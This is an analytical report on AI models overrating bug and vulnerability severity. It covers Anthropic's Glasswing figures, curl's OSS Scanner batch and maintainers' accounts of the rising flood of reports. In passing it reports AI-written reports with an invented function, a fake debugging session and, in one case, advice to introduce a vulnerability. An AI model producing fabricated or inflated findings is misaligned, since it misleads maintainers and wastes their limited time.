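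The paper suggests that training data contains outdated and conflicting accounts of older vulnerabilities, which confuse the models. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075), and the newer vulnerabilities may have been easier. Still, the result gives no sign that memorization inflated the models' accuracy. It also doesn't show whether their errors ran high or low, because F1 treats both alike.

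### Severity outside security

A task with lower stakes makes it easier to judge whether models overrate problems in general or mainly security problems. "Code smells" are signs of poor design, such as a class that does far too much. They make software harder to maintain but seldom endanger anyone. Saher tested Codex 5.5, an OpenAI model for programming, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 264 Java samples that professional developers had already judged. Half contained a smell, which the developers had rated minor, major or critical.

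False flags were fairly rare. Codex flagged 6 of the 132 clean samples and Claude flagged 13. The table gives the number of smells that each model both found and rated at the correct severity.

| Developers' rating | Codex 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 of 23 | 8 of 26 |
| Major | 23 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Critical | 9 of 24 | 17 of 27 |

Minor is the lowest rating and critical the highest, so every wrong rating of a minor smell was too high and every wrong rating of a critical smell was too low. Codex overrated 22 minor smells and underrated 15 critical ones, while Claude overrated 18 and underrated 10. Codex also misrated 10 major smells and Claude 16, but the figures don't separate overratings from underratings there. For each model, overratings would outnumber underratings overall unless at least 9 of Codex's 10 errors on major smells, and 12 of Claude's 16, were underratings.

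Codex in particular seems to have rated most smells "major", which would look inflated to a developer with a queue of minor smells and too low to one whose code had serious problems. A reviewer who had learned to lower every rating by one level would handle the minor smells better but would push many critical ones to the bottom of the queue.

Some of the models Feng and colleagues tested similarly avoided both ends of the scale, but their ratings of security reports also skewed high overall. This skew could be weaker for code smells, because a security report describes what an attacker could do next, which invites a model to imagine further harm, while an overly large class suggests little further harm. The two tests are only loosely comparable because they used different models, scales and raters.

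The controlled evidence for severity inflation therefore comes mainly from one study of security reports, with weaker support from the study of urgency. The tests of correct programs and pull requests instead provide strong evidence that the way people ask models to find problems can multiply false flags. Those results don't depend on how accurately the models rate the severity of real bugs.

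## Model ratings compared with expert ratings in deployed vulnerability searches

Companies that use AI models to search real software have collected far more severity ratings than any controlled test, and from newer models. The largest public record is Anthropic's. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the then-unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and lists the results in a public ledger. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can measure only this open-source part, because the partners often fix their own software without announcing it.

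### The first figures, April and May 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that human experts had checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model on 89% of them and were within one level on 98%. Neither figure shows whether the model's errors tended to overstate or understate severity.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a much larger count. The model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical.

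The announcement omits two figures that can be calculated by subtraction. Reviewers rejected 165 findings as false and, assuming they rated every real finding, judged another 493 to be real but less severe than the model had claimed. Overrated bugs therefore outnumbered false reports by about three to one. Out of every 100 findings, reviewers rated about 62 as high or critical, judged 28 to be less severe, and rejected 9 as false.

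The May count implies much less agreement than the 89% from April. Reviewers rated 31% of the findings they confirmed as real in May below high, so exact agreement on those findings was at most 69%, and lower if reviewers moved any from critical to high. Chance can't explain the difference, because a sample of 198 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The April sample may have included many medium and low findings that were easier to rate, or the April experts may have applied a more generous standard.

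Anthropic allowed for the downgrades in its forecast by applying the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 findings, and expected nearly 3,900 to be confirmed as high or critical. The announcement's headline figure, more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities found by Anthropic and its partners, did not include this adjustment, and the announcement did not identify who had rated them.

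### What maintainers made of the same findings

The firms work for Anthropic, whereas maintainers have to fix the bugs and explain them to users. Echo, a software supply chain company, made an early comparison with maintainers' ratings, using the 27 findings that had CVE entries by late May. Help Net Security reports that Claude had rated 8 of them critical, 15 high and 4 medium. Maintainers and independent CVSS scorers rated 1 critical, 16 high, 8 medium and 2 low. Claude rated 13 findings higher than they did and one lower, and its ratings were on average 0.56 levels higher.

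Two of the downgrades depended on the access an attacker would already need. In Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, Claude described an attacker who could control other users' workflows and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or low, because the attacker must already control an area of the system that holds a privileged internal credential. Claude also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO critical, while a security firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. To exploit it, an attacker must already have a root token for the whole cluster, and gains only the ability to read data.

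By September more maintainers had published ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. So maintainers put at least 44% of Claude's high and critical findings below high, up from the 31% that the firms had put there in May. Garrity suspects that Claude received only generic instructions on rating severity, but he can't test this because the ledger omits the CVSS answers behind each rating.

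Garrity's 91.5% is the share of findings Claude rated high or critical among those that also have a maintainer's rating. Claude had given those ratings to only 27% of its candidates in May. Cornelißen cites the 91.5% when advising teams to distrust a scanner that marks nine findings in ten as high or critical, but the figure doesn't measure how often Claude does so overall. It is much higher than 27% because Anthropic sends maintainers the critical and high findings first. Sending those first also leaves few mild ratings for maintainers to raise, which makes Claude's errors look more one-sided than they may be.

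Another selection effect works in the opposite direction. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and maintainers seldom publish one for something they consider an ordinary bug. The comparison therefore leaves out most findings that maintainers didn't consider vulnerabilities, and the gap across all reported findings could be wider than in Garrity's figures.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to defer to maintainers in most disagreements about severity, though not when it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. For reports sent before 2027, the deadline is 90 days at every severity level. Deferring to maintainers will matter more for reports sent from January 1, 2027, when the deadline starts to depend on severity. A maintainer who wants 45 days instead of 30 will then first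 have to spend time showing that the severity rating is wrong.

### The November table

The ledger is built to make later changes visible. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, including the ratings from Claude and the firm. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check them against the hash. If a firm revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new rating beside the original. The ledger displays ratings only after the maintainer has received the report.

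By November 2, 2026, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real. Anthropic had sent 1,862 findings to maintainers after a firm's review and another 3,225 without one. Anthropic published a full comparison of Claude's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings on the ledger.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
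| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude and the firms agreed exactly on 88.0% of the findings and were within one level on 97.9%, almost the same as in April. The second figure is nearly uninformative, because a program that labelled every finding "high" would be within one level of the firms 97% of the time. That program would agree exactly on only 65% of findings, so Claude's ratings are informative. Linearly weighted kappa is 0.77.

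Claude's severity ratings were slightly higher than the firms' on average, with a mean signed error of +0.08 levels. The firms lowered 169 ratings and raised 56. Nearly all of the upward bias was at the top of the scale, where the firms lowered 44% of Claude's critical ratings but only 3% of its high ones. The total numbers of findings rated high or critical were therefore almost the same, at 1,430 for Claude and 1,411 for the firms.

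This is a fairly mild problem for someone who reads the critical findings first, since the firms rated 280 of the 302 high or critical and only 22 lower. Lowering every critical rating by one level would reduce agreement with the firms from 170 of those findings to 110. The same discount might help by the maintainers' standard, since only one of the eight critical ratings in Echo's count held up.

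The firms lowered 14 critical findings to low and only 8 to medium. This suggests that the largest errors are more than ordinary imprecision, since slight overrating by Claude should produce fewer drops of three levels than of two. Missed preconditions could explain the pattern, because a bug that seems disastrous becomes nearly harmless if the attacker needs administrator access to exploit it.

Some of the errors are probably noise. Tenable, a security company that took part in Glasswing, describes in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* how it ran the model repeatedly with the same prompt and got different numbers of issues and different severity rankings. Critical is the highest rating, so when noise affects a critical rating, a reviewer's correction can only lower it.

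Anthropic attributes the gap to context. Maintainers often have severity rules that Claude can't see when it rates a finding, and the firms apply those rules. The Temporal and MinIO cases fit this explanation, although missing context alone doesn't explain why Claude's ratings are too high more often than too low.

### Downgrades missing from the table

The November table does not match the May count. The May count included 493 real findings that reviewers rated below Claude's high or critical rating. The November table contains only 57 such findings (8 + 14 + 23 + 12), although it covers everything on the ledger since November 2025. At least 436 of the earlier downgrades are therefore missing, unless the firms later revised their assessments.

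The most likely reason is the order in which Anthropic reports findings. A finding's ratings appear only after it reaches the maintainer, and Anthropic sends critical and high-severity findings first. If a firm lowers a bug to medium, the bug moves back in the queue and its downgrade stays out of the table. Thousands of confirmed findings were still waiting to be reported in November. Some of the missing 436 may also have been duplicates, or among the few that Anthropic assessed itself.

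The 88% therefore describes only the findings that Anthropic chose to report after the firms had rated them, and is a poor guide to how often experts agree with Claude's ratings in general. The May count is a better guide because it includes every high or critical finding that reviewers had assessed by then, whatever they decided. It may still overstate that agreement, because Anthropic may have sent its most promising candidates for review first. Help Net Security reports that Echo raised the same caution about the share of findings that were real.

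Claude may also have improved since May, and the table mixes several Claude models. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these effects without the ratings of the confirmed findings that have not been sent out. It is also unclear whether the firms see Claude's rating before choosing their own, which could raise the agreement.

### Findings that Claude rated medium or low

As of May, Claude had rated 16,817 candidates medium or low. The firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by then, and about 1,750 of those were in the high and critical group, so they had checked roughly 150 of the medium and low candidates, or less than 1%.

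In the November table, Claude rated 438 findings medium or low, and the firms raised 38 of them (9%) to high or critical, including three that went from low to critical. A reviewer who works down from the top of the queue would probably never have opened those three.

If the 9% rate held across all 16,817 findings, Claude would have rated about 1,460 severe flaws as mild. That isn't far below the roughly 1,740 milder bugs that the May downgrade rate implies among the 6,202 findings rated high or critical. Claude would then underrate severity about as often as it overrates it, and the inflation would be apparent mainly to people who start with the highest-rated findings.

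The 9% is probably too high, because findings that Claude rated low were more likely to reach the ledger if a firm had raised their severity, for the same reason that downgraded findings were less likely to. Firms could check this by rating a few hundred randomly chosen low and medium candidates, far fewer than the 6,376 findings they have already reviewed.

### Fifty reports to curl

The curl team has tested Claude's claims twice and published its reasoning. In May, it reduced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos to one of low severity. curl was an unusually hard target by then. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between two and three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these fixes were for published vulnerabilities. With so many flaws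 already fixed, even an accurate scanner would have found few severe ones.

The second, larger test was OSS Scanner, a free service Anthropic opened on October 8 that sends Claude's reports straight to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had too few people to check everything its models found. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports.

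Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a regular report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. That is a good result for validity. But Cornelißen (2026) objects in *OSS Scanner* that the review leaves out medium and low findings, which make up much of routine triage, and that a real bug can still have the wrong severity. Anthropic acknowledged that the scanner can overstate severity or misread a project's security assumptions.

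curl soon supplied some of the missing data. On November 5 the team received an email disclosing "45 security vulnerabilities", of which the scanner had rated 44 low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the outcome:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report advised the team to replace correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

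Severity inflation in the narrow sense was limited to one of the five confirmed vulnerabilities, which the scanner rated medium and curl rated low. The other problem was scope mismatch, with 36 reports wrongly classifying real bugs as vulnerabilities. The scanner had a category for ordinary bugs and put 23 other findings in it, but its criteria for a vulnerability differed from curl's. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

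curl had recently decided to stop treating far-fetched problems as low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted some of the 36 a year earlier. This change is unlikely to account for most of them. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

An accurate "low" label did little to reduce the work. The team still had to reach a verdict on every report, and Stenberg spread their publication over several days to ease the workload. He found the reports too long, and most of the suggested patches needed human effort before anyone could use them. On November 18, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. Users had never run into most of the problems, and Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if later batches are equally trivial.

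wolfSSL's experience was similar in one respect. Its representative told Anthropic that all but two of 74 reports were valid and that five became CVE entries, Cornelißen reports. That is 97% valid and 7% published as vulnerabilities. For curl the figures are 91% and 11%. In both projects the scanner was nearly always right that something was wrong, and rarely right that it deserved a security advisory.

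### VulnCheck's criticism and the replies

Garrity works for VulnCheck, the most persistent public critic of Glasswing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he argues that the results fall far short of the launch publicity. He counts 217 fixed findings out of 37,966, with only 15 new fixes since September. He traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its September analysis with an advertisement for its products, so it stands to gain from doubts about other people's severity ratings. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered the analysis.

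For the German site KIberblick, which runs a small AI vulnerability search of its own, Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's dashboard. He found the figures correct but some of the interpretations doubtful. The figure of 217 covers ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas the dashboard counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched. Garrity himself quoted a dashboard total of 421 patched findings in September, so by that measure the increase since then was 208, not 15.

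Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate in its ledger when it repeats another of Anthropic's own findings, and withdraws findings that repeat a publicly known issue. The rise in duplicates from two in September to 1,654 therefore means that Claude had reported many bugs more than once, which wastes maintainers' time. VulnCheck's Garrity took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the bugs while Anthropic held them back, but it isn't evidence of delay.

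The number of exploited flaws is also weak evidence. Two in 442 is about 0.5%, which is not unusual because few CVE entries of any kind show signs of exploitation, and Glasswing aims to get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions the true positive rate, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. Anthropic itself calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable. The rate covers only the findings that firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total, and it counts duplicates and the out-of-scope bugs mentioned earlier as true positives. Under this method, curl's batch would have a true positive rate of 91%, because 41 of the 45 reports described something real. VulnCheck cited an early tally of the same batch as evidence against Anthropic's rate, in which 19 of 34 reports were rejected, six were confirmed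 as low severity and nine were undecided. Both sides can be right about curl, because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that VulnCheck doesn't count as vulnerabilities.

### Severe flaws that held up

Claude has also found many problems that were as serious as it claimed. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake banking website that looked genuine. Anthropic lists the flaw as critical. It also lists as critical a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let an attacker with no account read the whole database. The Ghost flaw is one of the two that VulnCheck found attackers exploiting. Cornelißen notes that Stenberg, whose team rejected most of the scanner's reports, credits the scanner with finding one of the worst curl vulnerabilities of the last few years.

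Public records of serious vulnerabilities also rose at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts around 1,500 high and critical CVE entries from major organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the increase, and raters often dispute published severity scores like these. Still, an increase this large would be surprising if AI searches mostly found minor flaws and rated them as severe.

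Maintainers can't simply ignore the labels, because 62% of the high and critical findings in the May count deserved their rating. A team that stopped opening these findings because of the other 38% would have left more than a thousand serious flaws unread.

### Other companies' searches

Anthropic seems to be the only large AI developer that has published its model's severity ratings alongside those of reviewers. OpenAI reported that overstated severity fell by more than 90% during the Codex Security beta, but this is a relative change and can't be compared with Anthropic's downgrade rates. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers. These counts come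 from Anthropic and don't measure how often Mozilla or Cloudflare changed the model's severity ratings.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports several hundred open-source projects, has gone furthest in treating the severity label as only one input when ranking findings. In August it scanned 230 code repositories with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, after many of the projects had written threat models for the scans to follow. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports few false positives and some critical vulnerabilities, but gives no figures for severity. The foundation ranks its reports by how soon a maintainer should deal with them, given how people run the software. A high-severity finding in code that nobody reaches is ranked lower, with the reason given in the report.

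## Accounts and surveys from people who receive AI-generated reports

Comparing ratings shows how often a model overstates severity, but not how much of people's time that takes. The best evidence on time comes from maintainers and security teams who have written about the reports they receive. Most describe several problems at once: too many reports, false reports, very long reports and reports that overstate severity. Before 2026, overstated severity was rarely the main complaint.

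### From invented bugs to overstated ones

curl has one of the most detailed public records. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Seven maintainers shared the work. On average one of them replied within an hour, but assessing a report could take several people anything from hours to days. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

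Some reports were entirely made up. In a talk in October 2026, Stenberg went through an AI-written example in which the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was fake. The team wasted time checking it, and Stenberg describes the burnout of saying "This isn't real" many times a day.

When curl ended its bounty in February 2026, it also left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports. It returned to the platform in March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by then invented reports had largely stopped, the volume had doubled again, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15–16%. In one week in April the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg's weekly letter of April 11, 2026 says that reporters still tended to report "just bugs" and, in several cases, unclear documentation.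 In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, gave curl a list of 22 issues after a week's review. According to Stenberg's letter of June 12, the team was treating one as a vulnerability.

Stenberg's talk charted how many reports were vulnerabilities and how many were ordinary bugs, and his posts give approximate values. If the confirmed share stayed near 15%, and 43% of reports were ordinary bugs, about four in ten were neither. These probably include duplicates, which Stenberg attributes to several people running the same tools, and reports of behaviour that curl already documents. So even after invented reports stopped, many reports did not describe a new bug.

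*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that over the last few years the curl team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below "high". That doesn't show inflation, because it leaves out the severity the reporters had claimed. It also reports that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. This is better evidence of inflation, since random errors would produce some understatement. But people mostly report problems they believe are serious, and that alone would keep most understated ratings out of curl's queue.

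It is also unclear how much of the overstatement comes from AI. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the models are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, but that human reporters are too. curl can no longer compare reports made with and without AI, because all of the hundreds it received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent.

The workload has grown much faster than the team. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as writing that reports in May were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time. In his letter of October 24, Stenberg wrote that about ten reports had arrived each day for several days that month, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier, and that sorting them took up most of his week.

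Better reports have also made each check slower. According to Stenberg's slides, checking an issue takes hours to days, and longer for higher-quality reports, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. An experienced maintainer can quickly find that a reported function doesn't exist, but needs much more thought to decide whether a real bug could ever hurt a user.

### The Linux kernel and QEMU

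Linux kernel developers noticed the same change that spring, but their complaint was about the number of reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, wrote in March 2026 that the security list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to about ten a week when low-quality AI reports were common, and then to five to ten a day. Most of the latest reports were correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. For the first time, the team was also seeing duplicates every day, with two people reporting the same bug using slightly different tools.

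Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, said at a conference that month that the kernel team could handle the increase because it is large and widely distributed. Both remarks describe a large number of mostly accurate reports, which would have strained the list even if every severity rating had been correct, and neither mentions inflated severity.

The developers of QEMU, a program that emulates computers and runs virtual machines, also had trouble with severity. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) dates the rise in reports to about March. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. As reports became more plausible, the developers had to debate how much effort to spend on suspect ones to avoid missing a real problem.

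One report, nearly 4,000 words long, concerned migration, in which QEMU moves a virtual machine from one host to another by sending its state as a stream of data. The report came with a program written to corrupt the stream. After reading for a while, Bennée worked out the main point, which was that the receiving copy of QEMU shuts down if someone tampers with the stream. Bennée asks, "Is this really a critical issue?" and can't tell. The text seemed persuasive, so an expert on migration would probably have to look at it.

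Reading that report at 240 words a minute takes about 17 minutes, before any testing. The severity depends mostly on who could tamper with the stream in practice, which a short report could address in a sentence or two. The report's length and possible inflation made each other worse, because the reader had to find that condition among thousands of words before judging the claim.

Even a correct rating may not lead to a fix. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues are in code with too few maintainers. The developers have triaged these issues, but Bennée thinks anyone is unlikely to look at them again. QEMU also excludes some of its code from its security promises, including the component that emulates processors in software, so reports can easily treat bugs as security issues when QEMU does not.

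### A trap in Little CMS

Some projects still received false reports in the spring. To find out whether reporters were checking their claims, the maintainer of Little CMS, a library that converts colours between devices, added a comment to a harmless part of the code: "This can potentially be an overflow." The code looked vulnerable, but another part of the program had already checked the size of the data.

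Within days, "high importance vulnerability" reports about this imaginary overflow began to arrive, according to Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026). They contained no analysis or steps for reproducing the problem. Most senders didn't reply when the maintainer wrote back.

The trap shows that at least some people submitted claims that nobody had properly checked. It can't show how common this was, because the maintainer gives no count of the reports and doesn't know which tools produced them. The trap also didn't include similar code without the comment for comparison, so some scanners might have flagged the line anyway. Because the comment came from the project itself, a careful human reader would also give it weight, although they should then have looked for the size check. Stenberg's slides list taking comments into account as one way AI improves on older tools.

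The trap mainly tests whether reports are valid, since the overflow didn't exist. To test whether reporters inflate severity, a maintainer could pick several real but trivial bugs, put an alarming comment beside a random half of them, and compare the severities claimed for the two groups.

The same maintainer gives an example closer to severity inflation, in which the bug was real, at least in older versions, but reports exaggerated its importance. A malformed colour profile could make Little CMS read a few bytes past the end of its data, which caused some programs to stop with an error. The maintainer considers the bug impossible to exploit and had already fixed it when someone copied it from the public record of changes and obtained a CVE entry. Further reports followed, each more alarming than the last. This account gives only the maintainer's side of the dispute.

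### Google's pause and other companies' complaints

Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google suspended most of the bounty program for its own open-source software on October 1, 2026. Google blamed a large increase in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The program paid between $100 and $31,337, depending partly on severity. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and expects to give an update in early 2027.

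Google's statement seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote three weeks later that invented reports had practically disappeared. Money may explain part of the difference, because curl no longer pays for reports and Google did. Google may also be counting real but out-of-scope bugs as invalid. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google had named two separate problems in March: reports with an invented way to trigger a bug, and reports of bugs with little security impact. The October statement gives no figures for either, so we can't tell from it whether false reports or exaggerated ones were the main problem.

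In May, GitHub said that many AI-assisted reports lacked a working demonstration, relied on unrealistic attacks, or covered issues that its rules already excluded, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. Relying on unrealistic attacks is a form of severity inflation, and reporting excluded issues is a scope mismatch. In the same article, Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, accepts that a tool for exploring code should lean towards speculation, but he calls the same bias "ruinous" in a triage queue because dismissing each speculative finding takes human attention.

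### A real bug closed after an inflated report

Exaggeration can also hurt the person who sends the report. The security researcher who applied Spence's signalling theory to AI-generated reports described such a case from early 2026. The researcher had found a flaw in a desktop application and could reproduce it on demand. While the company was still assessing the report, the researcher reread it and noticed that it overstated what the bug made possible.

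The report described remote code execution, but the attacker needed local access. It called the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim does nothing, but the application had to be in a particular state first. It listed four categories of weakness to make the bug look more serious, and included a long argument that the bug was within the program's rules. It opened by stating that none of its claims were speculative, though several were. The researcher sent a correction with more modest claims and fuller evidence, but the company closed the report, finding "no security impact".

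The researcher thinks the exaggerated framing destroyed the credibility of a sound technical claim. That is plausible, but the company had the corrected version before it decided. The bug may simply have had too little impact once described accurately, and the company hasn't published its reasoning. Sending comparable reviewers plain and inflated reports of the same bug would test whether the framing matters.

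If the researcher is right, severity inflation can also leave real flaws unfixed, a harm that maintainers don't mention in their complaints. A reviewer who finds that the attack isn't remote may stop reading before reaching the part of the report that is correct.

### What it costs to check the findings

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Contrast Security, which sells tools for protecting running software. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315, and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them high severity. Stenberg quoted the example in his October talk, and his wording suggests that reviewing the findings actually cost $128,000.

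The original makes clear that this is a projection. In Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, the calculation is

$72 an hour × ½ hour × 3,560 findings = $128,160

The arithmetic is right, and 1,780 hours is more than ten months of full-time work for one engineer. But the half hour is an assumption, as is someone checking every finding, and Contrast Security itself says many findings don't deserve a check.

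The $128,000 is an estimate of what the volume of findings costs. It assumes that a team checks all 3,560, so inflated severity labels affect only the order of the checks and add nothing to the total. Inflation would add to the cost if the team checked only the 1,000 high-severity findings, which would take 500 hours and cost $36,000. If half of those labels were too high, the team would spend $18,000 of that on findings it would otherwise have left for later.

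In its second test, Contrast Security ran three AI scanners on a smaller Java application and checked every finding rated high or critical. Several of the highest-rated findings were in code that no user's input could reach. The simplest scanner gave very different ratings to pieces of code that did the same thing, and some findings moved between critical and high when scans were repeated. However, the company doesn't report what share of these findings it downgraded, and its counts are inconsistent. The scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, 63 in total, but the company reports 59 different findings, three of them found by all three scanners, which would require a total of at least 65.

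Contrast Security also estimated the cost of scanning the large application more carefully, using specialised agents that trace how data moves through the program. The total would be $65,000–150,000, including $43,000–107,000 for computing. That leaves roughly $22,000–43,000 for human work, compared with $128,000 for the cheap scan, which would be a large gain for a team short of engineers rather than money. The company presents the careful scan as little improvement because the total cost is similar. Its estimate is extrapolated from a partial scan, and its own product competes with such scanners.

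### The flaw that Apple's limit kept out

In August 2026, news reports described a serious macOS flaw hidden by a flood of weak AI reports (Leong, 2026, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, drawing on the *Financial Times*). Bynario, an Italian security startup, used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. One, in Screen Sharing, could give an attacker full control of a Mac and had an estimated black-market price of $100,000 to $200,000.

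Apple's engineers never received the report, because Apple had limited how many reports each researcher could have open and Bynario had reached its limit. Apple set the limit after receiving many convincing reports of flaws that were either invented or purely theoretical. False and exaggerated reports therefore contributed to the problem indirectly, by leading Apple to restrict all researchers.

A limit like this also moves some of the triage to the sender. Someone who has 50 findings and can submit only a few has to choose which to send Apple, and inflated ratings make that choice harder. If the model rates 30 of the 50 "high", the sender may use up the limit on minor bugs before getting to the worst one. Leong doesn't say how Bynario chose what to send first, so this may not be what happened.

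### The Linux Foundation survey

Individual accounts come mostly from people with complaints, so a survey should give a broader picture. The largest recent one, the Linux Foundation's survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, mainly concerns proposed code changes. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results.

Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests their projects received were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. Maintainers of these large projects ranked burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects worried more about code quality. About a third of projects had a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. Three in four maintainers used AI to help check contributions,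 and about a quarter had no specific check for AI-assisted code.

Contributors described their own habits more favourably than maintainers did. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to submitting it unchecked. About one in five never disclosed using AI. People rarely admit to being careless, so the maintainers' estimates may be more accurate, though they are still impressions rather than counts.

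The category "low quality or AI-generated" groups good changes written with AI with useless ones, so projects could report a growing share even if the quality of contributions were improving. A Linux Foundation invitation to what appears to be the same survey asked for volunteers who contribute to or maintain open-source software, whether or not they use AI. Volunteers may have stronger views than other developers, and maintainers of large projects are only part of the sample of 234.

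The survey supports the claim that AI-assisted work adds to the load on maintainers, particularly in large projects. But none of the results Zorz reports concern severity, so they can't show how much of maintainers' burnout comes from exaggerated reports. It would be more useful to ask maintainers to take their last ten security reports and compare the severity each reporter claimed with the severity the project assigned.

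### Separating the four harms

A high volume of reports causes harm even when the reports are good. In April 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for reports on open-source projects, paused its payouts. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI was helping people find flaws faster and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Accurate severity ratings would help projects choose what to fix first, but the backlog would remain.

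When a report is false, the effort of checking it is wasted. pm215 (2026), commenting in *Everyone insane or what?*, a discussion of AI code review on the Linux news site LWN, points out that correcting a mistaken human reviewer teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false positives are "pure loss". Another developer replied that a false warning can still reveal code that needs an explanatory comment. An overstated report of a real bug is usually less wasteful than a false one, because the project gets a bug to fix.

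Length adds reading time to every report, whether it is true or false. Stenberg complains that each report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. He says a good report starts with a person briefly explaining the problem in their own words. The added reading time is the easiest harm to separate from the others, because shortening a report changes neither the bug nor its severity.

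Inflated severity creates work because people act on the label. When a reporter calls an ordinary bug a vulnerability, curl's maintainers have to decide whether it is one before doing anything else. If they accept a far-fetched problem as a vulnerability, they have to write an advisory, and everyone who distributes or uses curl may have to respond. Handling reports in secret also limits who can help. When curl decided in October to handle minor vulnerabilities in public, Stenberg acknowledged that each report would take as much work as before, but he hoped more people would share it. With accurate labels, many of those reports would have gone to the public bug tracker from the start.

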